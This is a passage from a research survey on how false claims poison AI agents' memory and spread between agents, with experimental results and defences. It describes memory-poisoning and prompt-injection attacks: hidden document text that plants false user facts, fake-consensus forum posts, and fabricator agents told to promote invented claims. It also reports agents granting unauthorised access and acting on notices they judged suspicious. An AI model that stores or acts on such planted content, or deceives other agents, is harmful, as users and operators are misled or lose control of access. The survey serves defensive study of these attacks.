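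A test of budget approvals gave the same result for flat claims, whatever their source. When Alice really was an admin but a flat, false record listed her as a viewer, all three models Kwon tested denied her legitimate requests every time, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes.

Some hedges had little effect. Four of the five models granted access as often when a claim was hedged with "reportedly" as when it was stated flatly. Kwon examined the written reasoning behind 19 grants for each of three models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet discussed it in 18 of its 19 and granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon added for comparison, made unauthorised grants on only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so current frontier models may well handle hearsay better than the five in the table.

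Retrieval does not filter out doubtful records. Kwon measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. "Alice is probably an admin" scored 0.91 against the same claim without "probably", and a confident paraphrase of that claim scored 0.90. A search for Alice's role would therefore find a doubtful record about as easily as a confident one.

### Labels, distrust and a second source

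One remedy is to label the record "unverified". With mem0's records, the label reduced unauthorised grants from 72% to between 28% for Llama and 52% for Sonnet. In another version of the task, where Kwon wrote the memory directly, it reduced Sonnet's rate from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. Expressing the doubt in the claim itself works better. Kwon suggests that a model can ignore a separate label because the sentence beside it is still as confident as before.

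The label also caused needless escalations when the memory was correct. When the record gave Alice's true rank, Haiku escalated 74% of requests, Sonnet 42% and Qwen none.

Kwon next told the agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. This stopped all unauthorised grants in the access task, but all five models also escalated every request when the memory was correct. In terms of the filter described earlier, the miss rate $\beta$ fell to zero and the false alarm rate $\alpha$ rose to 100%. The agents had no other evidence about Alice's rank, so they couldn't make a decision without disobeying the instruction.

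Access to a second source solved this problem. Kwon gave three of the models a company directory with Alice's true rank and told them to check the memory against it. The models granted no unauthorised requests, escalated nothing, and still granted the requests that Alice's rank allowed. The directory also worked without the instruction to distrust the memory. Kwon concludes that an agent should never depend on a single memory for a decision with serious consequences.

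However, the directory was correct by design. The test shows that agents can use a reliable source to overrule a bad memory, but not what they would do if both sources were questionable. If someone had filled the directory from the same message that produced the memory, checking it would not corroborate the memory.

The other scenarios were also artificial, and Kwon ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word and tends to repeat its answers. The percentages therefore describe a fixed set of cases and are not estimates of how often such failures happen in real use. The difference between flat and hedged wording still appeared when Kwon reran part of the experiment on three models at a temperature of 0.7.

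### Preserving doubt in the record

Developers can also try to stop the software from removing the doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon changed the extraction prompt to instruct the model to keep any hedge or attribution. On hearsay, this reduced unauthorised grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Confident statements from authoritative sources stayed confident, and the agent continued to act on them. The new prompt doesn't protect against a liar who writes confidently, because the message contains no doubt to preserve.

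A record's layout also affects whether the doubt it expresses survives later rewriting. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms with the same content. One put the source and certainty in a bracketed aside, and the other gave each its own labelled line. A model then condensed the records to a very tight word limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled records and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Kwon published a prediction before repeating the test with Haiku on 60 new claims, and found a gap of 15.6 points. Making the aside longer did not help.

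Even with labels, Haiku dropped either the doubt or the whole claim about 70% of the time. Labels also tended to fail when sources disagreed, because the format had only one line for the source. This is a serious weakness for the purchasing agent, because its most important records may be those where a new message and an old invoice give different account numbers.

### From a message board to long-term memory

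An agent can start this process without its owner asking it to read anything. Zhang and colleagues traced it through three stages: exposure, memory and behaviour. The agent first reads a false post during a background check. The post then remains in the current session, or the agent writes it to a lasting file. When the owner later asks a question, the post affects the answer.

The researchers built MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, to control every post without misleading anyone's real agent. Their five test agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, such as "bold" and "skeptical". The false posts covered software versions with known security flaws, fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and invented academic papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each agent's answer repeated or avoided the false advice, and the researchers checked a sample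 of its verdicts by hand.

In the first experiment, the agent read the post and answered a question in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment endorsed it, the bold agent gave a misled answer in 61.1% of cases and the skeptical one in 16.7%. The average for all five agents was about 47%. Apparent consensus influenced the agents more than the moderator's authority did, which is worrying because an attacker can easily fake consensus with several accounts.

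The version without consensus always included at least one comment expressing doubt, so the experiment can't separate the persuasive effect of agreement from the protective effect of dissent. In the conformity tests by Soffer and colleagues, a single correct peer didn't provide protection on average, but that peer gave no reasons.

Web search did not reliably protect the agents. They could decide whether to use it, and they had no accurate information to find about the financial services, which were fictional. In that domain, the bold agent's share of misled answers rose from 66.7% to 91.7% when it could search.

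In the second experiment, the agent read the post, did some unrelated tasks and then received a request to save what it had learned. The researchers varied how explicit the request was. They asked their question in a new session, so the agent could recall the post only from long-term memory. A third experiment repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones, in a feed that kept growing. The table gives the results without web search.

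| Owner's request to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | Among 20 posts: saved | Among 20 posts: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

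The two highest rates, 91.1% saved and 75.6% misled later, depended on the most explicit request and on a single post that had both a moderator's authority and unanimous support. The owner did not mention the post in any of these requests. When web search was available in the new session, the rate of being misled fell from 75.6% to 42.2%.

Adding harmless posts to the feed made the attack much weaker. After the most explicit request, the agent saved the false post about a third as often as it did without them, and the rate of misled answers fell by more than three quarters. Each figure appears to come from 45 runs (five agents and nine scenarios), so 17.8% is eight runs. Chance probably explains why a direct instruction led to fewer saves than a polite request in the crowded feed.

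No false post reached long-term memory without a request to save. That should not reassure owners whose agents take notes on their own initiative. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in a benchmark that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

All these results come from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February 2026 would remove a background check from the session's transcript if there was nothing to report. OpenClaw's documentation describes an optional setting that starts each check in a fresh session. This should prevent the direct carry-over seen in the first experiment, but it would not help if the agent wrote the false post to a memory file during the check.

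### False facts about the user

Storage can also make a stranger's claim look as if it came from the user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which hidden text in a document shared by the user makes an assistant store a false fact about that user. The fact might be a preference for a certain brand or a habit of sending exported files to a particular address. It stays in memory until a later conversation makes it relevant. Unlike the posts on MissClaw, the document contains instructions to the model, so this is prompt injection aimed at memory.

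The researchers tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, all using the same basic attack text. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and other realistic material. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. The other 200 concerned actions, such as how the assistant should use its tools. For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the document.

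The table shows how often each assistant stored the false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often that memory influenced a related task after the software retrieved it.

| Model | Stored: preferences and beliefs | Stored: actions | Used once retrieved: preferences and beliefs | Used once retrieved: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
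| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Retrieval was rarely an obstacle. A separate model chose which memories to bring into the conversation, and it selected the false one in 90% to 98% of related tasks but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

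$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

For related tasks, Pulipaka and colleagues found this rate to be 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and beliefs and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefits from rarely storing false memories about actions, since it used most of the relevant ones it retrieved. The researchers think false memories influence the assistant because they resemble ordinary context about the user, so it can follow them while still appearing to do what the user asked.

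The software around the model also affected what was stored. When a separate program decided what to store after the conversation, GPT-5.5's storage rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 64.2% to 13.6%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

Optimised instructions not to store memories from outside documents reduced the rate at which Kimi stored false memories about preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false memories, even under the adapted attack. The study did not systematically test whether users could protect themselves by reviewing, correcting or deleting what their assistants had stored.

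## How false beliefs spread between agents and outlast their source

A stored belief can spread beyond the agent that holds it. Suppose the purchasing agent has saved the supplier's new account number and sends it to the company's bookkeeping agent, which had asked for the supplier's details. The bookkeeping agent enters the number in a shared supplier list. When the next invoice arrives, the purchasing agent checks the list, finds the same number and counts the match as confirmation, even though both copies came from one post in the supplier channel.

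The false claim could spread through this chain without anyone lying, except perhaps the first sender. Each agent accepted the claim, remembered it and repeated it, and the repetition looked like new evidence to the next reader.

The mistake lies in the counting. Let $\Lambda$ be the number of times likelier a report of the claim is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, $n$ independent reports of equal quality change the odds to

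$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid n \text{ reports})}{P(\text{false} \mid n \text{ reports})} = \Lambda^{n}\,\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}.$$

If every report after the first is a copy of it, the exponent should stay at 1. For a claim with a 10% chance of being true and $\Lambda = 4$, one report raises the chance to 31% and three independent reports raise it to 88%, but three copies of one report leave it at 31%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists agent memory and consensus among agents as settings where several texts often come from one source. Reports that share a source can also contain some information of their own, so treating them as one report may discard evidence.

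### Copies taken as confirmation

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. The researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as reports from invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
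|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Two reprints were enough to persuade the two smaller models, and adding a note that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note every time. Without the note, its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed nearly everything after a single report. The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

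More copies were not always more persuasive. With ten copies, Llama's rate fell back to 44% and phi4's to 50%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) likewise found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. It also found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when they were already inclined to make that mistake. Agents that run on the same model may therefore be especially convincing to each other when they are wrong.

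### One fabricator among six agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a setting in which the whole loop could run. They wrote 540 claims about things that do not exist, across eight subject areas and four levels of plausibility. The most plausible read like ordinary news, such as a pop group gaining a member, and the least plausible were impossible, such as the discovery of the largest prime number.

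In the main experiment, six agents running on the same model considered a claim about something invented. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim. The other five were "honest", meaning only that they had no instructions to favour it. The agents shared a simulated web that at first held real background pages, none of which mentioned the invented thing. The fabricator began by sending a message and publishing an article in support of the claim.

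In each of the ten rounds that followed, an agent searched the web and saw the top three results, its neighbours' latest messages and its own private memory. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or declared itself uncertain, gave its neighbours a short reason and rewrote its memory. The fabricator published another article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim. Other agents could find these articles from the next round on.

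The acceptance rate in round $t$ is the share of honest agents that accept the claim,

$$R(t) = \frac{n_{\text{accept}}(t)}{n_{\text{honest}}},$$

where $n_{\text{accept}}(t)$ counts the honest agents that accept in that round and $n_{\text{honest}}$ counts all the honest agents, five in the main experiment. Yu and colleagues measured $R(10)$ for ten models and three network layouts, which determined who could message whom. They also asked each model about each claim directly, with no messages, search results or memory. The table averages the final rates over the three layouts.

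| Model | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Across the separate layouts, final acceptance ranged from 33.7% (Claude Opus 5) to 96.0% (Qwen3-32B), compared with 0% to 9.1% when the researchers asked directly. The starting rates were low partly because the researchers had dropped candidate claims that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence.

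Larger models were no better at rejecting false claims. Acceptance rose with size across the three smallest Qwen models and fell only slightly in the largest, while the two Llama models hardly differed. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge may have more ways to make an invented claim fit. On average, the four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and even 82.4% of the impossible ones. They accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

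False beliefs also affected later advice. For 260 of the claims, the researchers asked the honest agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as smart wristbands. The invented item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of answers, depending on the model and whether it could search again.

### How much the loop contributes

In two of the published transcripts, an agent mistakes repetition for evidence. In one, an agent running on GPT-5.5 finds a single article about an invented wristband and answers that it is uncertain, because no independent source supports the article. A round later, its search returns three articles, all by members of the group, and it accepts the claim and publishes a fourth. In the other, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent first asks for corroboration of an invented Amazon division. It then finds a second article repeating the claim, describes the two as independent sources,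 and accepts the claim.

For Qwen3-8B, though, the loop added very little. That model accepted 85.0% of claims with web search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone and 6.6% with memory alone. When honest agents never published anything, acceptance was still 83.1%. In a further test without any interaction, the model accepted 88.1% of claims when one of ten search results was a fabricated article. Most of the false beliefs in this model came from trusting search results, but the researchers did not run the same breakdown on the stronger models.

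The stronger models' acceptance rates also depended on which model played the fabricator. When Qwen3-8B did, on a sample of 100 claims, acceptance was 10.0% for Claude Opus 5, 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.5. In the main experiment, where agents faced fabricators of their own kind (Claude against Claude, for example), the rates in the same network layout were 47.2%, 34.0% and 52.3%. Part of the gap may come from the smaller sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a weak model's articles persuade strong models less.

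The study included no true claims, so an agent that rejected everything unfamiliar would have had a perfect score. Companies do release wristbands, so an agent isn't obviously foolish to believe an article about a new one when nothing contradicts it, but accepting impossible claims is harder to excuse.

### After the source has gone

To test whether agents keep accepting a false claim after its source goes quiet, Yu and colleagues stopped the fabricator from round 5 onward and let the honest agents continue. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with every agent able to message every other. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

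However, the test removed only the fabricator. Its articles stayed on the web, and the honest agents kept their memories. Search alone produced the full effect in Qwen3-8B, so the articles may be the main reason the false beliefs persisted, with memory contributing little.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a setting without a searchable web. In their 120 stories, an object moves between several places while five agents each see only some of the moves. Together they know enough to work out where it ended up. Two agents see the last move, and in half the runs one of them lies about it. Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, a majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.2% of runs with a liar.

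The researchers then ran GPT-5.5 agents with the liar leaving before the discussion began, either after giving its account or without giving one. The remaining four agents reached the right answer in 93 of 120 runs when they had heard nothing from the liar, and in about 37 when they had heard the lie. By the end of the discussion, 197 of the 480 remaining agents still endorsed the false location. These agents had an honest eyewitness among them, and more than 90% of those who discussed the matter cited that witness's account, so they often failed to prefer the true evidence even though they knew of it.

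Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves, which helped only partly. Observers who read the finished discussion settled on the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but they did not find the true location more often. When observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one also fell.

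A belief may also persist because each agent sees the others holding it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small models how many of ten peers accepted a weather forecast and measured the chance that the model would accept it too. That chance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers agreed and then rising steeply. They used these responses to simulate 30 connected agents, some of which would never give up the belief. Once the whole group held the belief, removing the stubborn agents' pressure did not reduce it. Their main model had only 3 billion parameters and received no contrary evidence, so the result illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence of how strong it is in current agents.

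### Correcting a claim that has spread

Yu and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen3-8B with all 540 claims, again with every agent connected to every other. The fabricator stopped at round 5 in each case.

| Remedy | When it applied | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | From the start | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on the original web pages | From the start | 83.4% |
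| One article refuting the claim | From round 6 | 57.1% |
| Platform message to every honest agent that the claim is false | From round 6 | 27.8% |

The official pages never mentioned the invented things, so labels that encouraged agents to trust those pages more gave them almost no reason to doubt the claim. The refutation did address the claim, but agents had to find it through a search that returned only three results, where it competed with all the supporting articles. The broadcast reached every agent directly and reduced the share of claims accepted by all five honest agents from 81.5% to 10.9%.

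The two corrections that worked require someone to know which claim is false. Yu and colleagues did not test a false correction. If agents believe the platform's notices mainly because they come from the platform, an attacker who can post one could presumably use it to discredit true claims.

Warnings may work better when they describe the threat more precisely. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports on ideas and goals that agents pass to each other in ordinary messages and save in files, so they remain after an agent's context is cleared. The ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

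### Agreeing now and remembering later

An agent that gives in to a group might only be going along with it temporarily. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from lasting false memory in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people misremember the same thing, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

Thirteen models first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. They then read a conversation in which other agents supported a plausible wrong answer. In one version, the agents agreed with each other. In another, they had five assigned roles: one stated the wrong answer, one added invented details, one stressed that the group agreed, one spoke as an expert, and one expressed doubt before agreeing. The researchers measured momentary agreement by asking the question again in the same conversation.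 They measured lasting memory by having the conversation condensed into a summary of beliefs, then asking the question in a new session with only that summary as background.

Their main measure is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone and incorrectly afterwards. The table shows this share for six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary group, same conversation | Ordinary group, later from memory | Assigned roles, same conversation |
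|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

After an ordinary group conversation, the effect was weaker in twelve of the thirteen models when they relied on a stored summary instead of the conversation. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse with the summary. Only GPT-5 lost nearly all of the effect. Xu and colleagues attribute the general decline to memory decay, but the software returned the summary to the model unchanged. A likelier reason is that a short summary puts less pressure on a model than a conversation with several agents. Assigned roles made the immediate effect stronger in nine of the thirteen models.

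The figures for lasting memory after assigned roles are less reliable because some of them conflict. For GPT-5, the paper reports that only 1.67% of right answers changed, but also that the overall error rate in the same condition was 39.33%, up from 17.63% when the model answered alone. A 1.67% shift would mean that the coordinated story had almost no lasting effect, and the error rate could not have exceeded 19.0%. Several other models' figures conflict in the same way.

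Two prompts reduced the immediate effect. The first told the model to decide on its own answer before considering the group's and to justify any change. The second told it to examine how the others were trying to persuade it. With assigned roles, the first prompt cut GPT-4o's rate from 56.0% to 17.0%, and the second cut it to 25.2%.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned models, and the results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Llama trained only to resist false stories changed 18.2% of its correct answers under pressure from assigned roles, down from 99.5%. But when the other agents gave the correct answer, it abandoned 38.5% of its own correct answers, apparently because it had learned to oppose whatever the group said. Adding examples in which the group was helpful reduced that figure to 1.1%, and the rate under false pressure was 21.5%. The team reports an average reduction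 of 74.4% from its defences.

### Groups in which nobody lies

False information can also enter through an honest agent that has read a bad source. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to none, some or all of three agents and had them debate a question. No agent had instructions to deceive. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement.

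A group with one misinformed member often still gets the right answer, but Becker and colleagues found that debate in such groups was never significantly better than a majority vote without debate. The vote counted three separate answers from the same model, and the model saw the false passage for as many of them as there were misinformed agents in the debate. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate helped when two or all three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote.

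Misinformed agents disagreed with their peers far more often than other agents did, which gave them more chances to win someone over. In a given disagreement, a peer switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to any other agent's. Speaking order also mattered. The misinformed answer prevailed in 24% to 62% of cases when its holder spoke last, and in at most 17% when its holder spoke first.

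On the common-sense questions, true information spread more effectively than false information. Correctly informing one agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while misinforming one agent caused 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. Yan and colleagues found the reverse in their study, where agents endorsed the false account more readily than the true one. Their liar deliberately defended a story about events that most of the other agents had not seen, whereas agents answering a common-sense question can check an answer against what they already know.

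In experiments by Becker and colleagues, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage and voted on the answer. When the passage was true, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The warning tested by Robinson and colleagues did much worse, removing most of the benefit agents got from good advice. But Becker and colleagues used fewer than 200 questions in each comparison, so they could have missed a small drop in accuracy. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy.

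The debates used only passages that GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, two of the three debating models, had both judged to support the wrong answer. On the two tasks with only two possible answers, such passages harmed a single agent three to seven times as much as other passages did, so the losses in these debates are closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

### Manipulation on Moltbook and the open web

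All the experiments above took place in closed settings, and evidence from real use covers only parts of the loop. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which several AI assistants recommended a nonexistent smart wristband as a top choice after paid services had filled the web with articles promoting it. This confirms that planted articles can change what assistants tell people, but not that the assistants' answers then misled other agents.

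Many posts on Moltbook, the message board for agents, could start such a chain. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classified 228,684 posts from late January to mid-February 2026 and judged 18.28% of them harmful. Most of those were manipulative (12.88% of all posts), meaning they used false authority, urgency or similar pressure. Another 3.7% were toxic, and 1.48% were malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal credentials. The manipulative category is the least certain because the classifier and the human reviewers disagreed about it most often, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too much.

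Much of the volume came from very few sources. Two accounts, probably under one operator, produced 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in one minute. Some of these posts contained hidden instructions meant to get readers to upvote and follow. A few days later, Moltbook introduced a test to keep out such automated posting by humans, but 10a Labs notes that people can get around it. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a larger collection, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections and 50,926 with signs of schemes to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency.

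When several accounts on the board agree, one person may be running them all. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts under different names, matching hours of activity, numbered variants of one name and accounts that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs. Any one sign can have an innocent explanation, and only 20 agents showed three or more. Still, a reader that counts names will sometimes count the same operator several times. The smaller models tested by Metales and colleagues did worst in this situation.

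10a Labs measured what agents on Moltbook could encounter, but did not test whether any agent believed, stored or acted on it. Many posts may have had little effect. In the data used for *Agents in the Wild*, 55.1% of posts received no comments, although an agent can read a post and save its contents without commenting.

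## Judging a message by its content before storing it

A filter that checks a message before it is stored can reject a false claim while there is only one copy and the original message is still available. Once the claim has spread, someone has to know that it is false, and a correction has to reach every agent that accepted it. The filter also makes the judgement $J(m, M_t)$ a separate step, so the software can enforce the result.

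A model may still act on a message it has judged suspicious if nothing enforces that judgement. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices that asked for login details, payments or changes to schedules and procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages. The rating stayed in the model's context, but a low rating did not block the tools. Even for notices it had rated 3 or lower, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out the harmful action 27% of the time and Qwen3-14B 99% of the time, with the other three models in between. The user's request probably explains part of this, since harmful actions became rarer when the researchers removed the direct requests. Rating the notices did help somewhat, as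 harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left out that step.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts the filters that act before storage into three kinds. Some scan the content of a message, some record provenance and admit only verified entries, and some score each entry by how unusual it looks.

A filter that reads content has to compare it with something, and what it compares against limits what it can find. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) compares each extracted fact with the text it came from, and counts a stored fact as contamination if it is wrong relative to that text. Such a gate might have stopped mem0 from adding a date to the rumour about Alice. But it would pass a note that faithfully repeats a false account number, because the note matches its source.

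### Comparing messages with written criteria

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for groups of agents that hold private information at several levels of sensitivity. An agent may send a message to another only if its permission level is at least as high as the recipient's. A language model then picks out every identity in the message, and the software checks whether each one is authentic. The message fails if any identity is fake.

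The last check concerns the content. The system keeps a library of $n$ criteria, $q_1, \dots, q_n$, each written in ordinary language, and measures how close the message is in meaning to each of them. With $\theta$ as the threshold, the detection function is

$$D(m) = \begin{cases} 1, & \text{if } \mathrm{Sim}(m, q_i) > \theta \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

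A message with $D(m) = 1$ from a sender with sufficient permission goes into the part of memory reserved for its security level. All other messages go into "junk memory", a separate layer for irrelevant or harmful material. A language model periodically reviews what the system has stored. Junk memory resembles quarantine, but Mao and colleagues intend it mainly for material the agent should not use rather than for messages waiting for a check.

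A high similarity score doesn't establish that a message is true, because these scores mostly reflect what a text is about and how it is phrased. Two messages that give different account numbers for the same supplier will score almost the same against any criterion, so if one passes, the other very probably will too. In Kwon's measurements, even removing the word "probably" from a claim barely changed its similarity score. A criterion that requires verified information may favour messages that mention verification, which a liar can easily do. Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem either. A message has to resemble all of them, so each new criterion can only reduce the number of messages that pass, whether true or false.

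Mao and colleagues tested the system with six agents and one attacker. In an information interference attack, the attacker repeatedly sends false or irrelevant messages to crowd out what the target knows. In an identity manipulation attack, it poses as a trusted agent until the target confuses the two. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail. The two datasets describe ordinary social relationships and a company's employees.

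| Attack and dataset | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without it, turn 5 | Without it, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information interference, social | 96.9% | 88.5% | 26.9% | 14.4% |
| Information interference, company | 87.6% | 59.4% | 29.6% | 18.1% |
| Identity manipulation, social | 77.5% | 45.8% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| Identity manipulation, company | 71.7% | 43.8% | 23.5% | 21.3% |

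AgentSafe stopped far more attacks than the undefended system, but its protection weakened over time. By turn 50, more than half of the identity attacks succeeded on both datasets. The experiment compared only the whole system with no defense, so it doesn't show how much the criteria added to the permission and identity checks.

The researchers' measures of success also favour this type of filter. For attacks on memory, they compared the agent's later answers with the expected answers, again by text similarity. A payment instruction with one wrong account number would look very similar to the correct one. They did not measure how many trustworthy messages ended up in junk memory.

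The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2. All are old, and a current model might do better or worse at each step. The similarity test is weak with any model, though, because similarity alone doesn't show which of two account numbers is real.

### Reading a model's attention patterns

When a language model processes text, its attention heads give each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next step of the computation. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that untrustworthy messages tend to receive more attention than sound ones, and that different faults activate different heads. The paper's method, A-Trust, uses these patterns to score a message without prompting the model to judge it.

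A-Trust looks for six faults, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. A message may be factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For a message $m$ of $|m|$ tokens, let $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ assigns to token $i$ from the last position in the text. The software takes the geometric mean over the message,

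$$a^{l,h}(m) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{|m|} \alpha_i^{l,h}\right)^{1/|m|},$$

and averages the result over all layers. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 32 numbers, one for each head position. Six small statistical models (logistic regressions) convert them into six probabilities, one for each fault. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

These models were trained on more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had only one of the six faults. The table shows how well the models separated each fault from everything else.

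| Fault | Faulty messages flagged | Other messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 99% | 2% |
| Unclear | 98% | 9% |
| Badly written | 95% | 6% |
| Illogical | 95% | 9% |
| Biased | 93% | 10% |
| Factually wrong | 91% | 33% |

Judging factual accuracy, which matters most for a stored belief, produces by far the highest false alarm rate. He, Dai and colleagues therefore use two thresholds for it. The system accepts messages that score below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search.

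Some of the other faults were easy to spot because GPT-4o had written them on request. In one irrelevant message, an agent responds to an arithmetic problem about buying apples by discussing honey in Egyptian tombs, which a person who wants to divert a payment has no reason to do.

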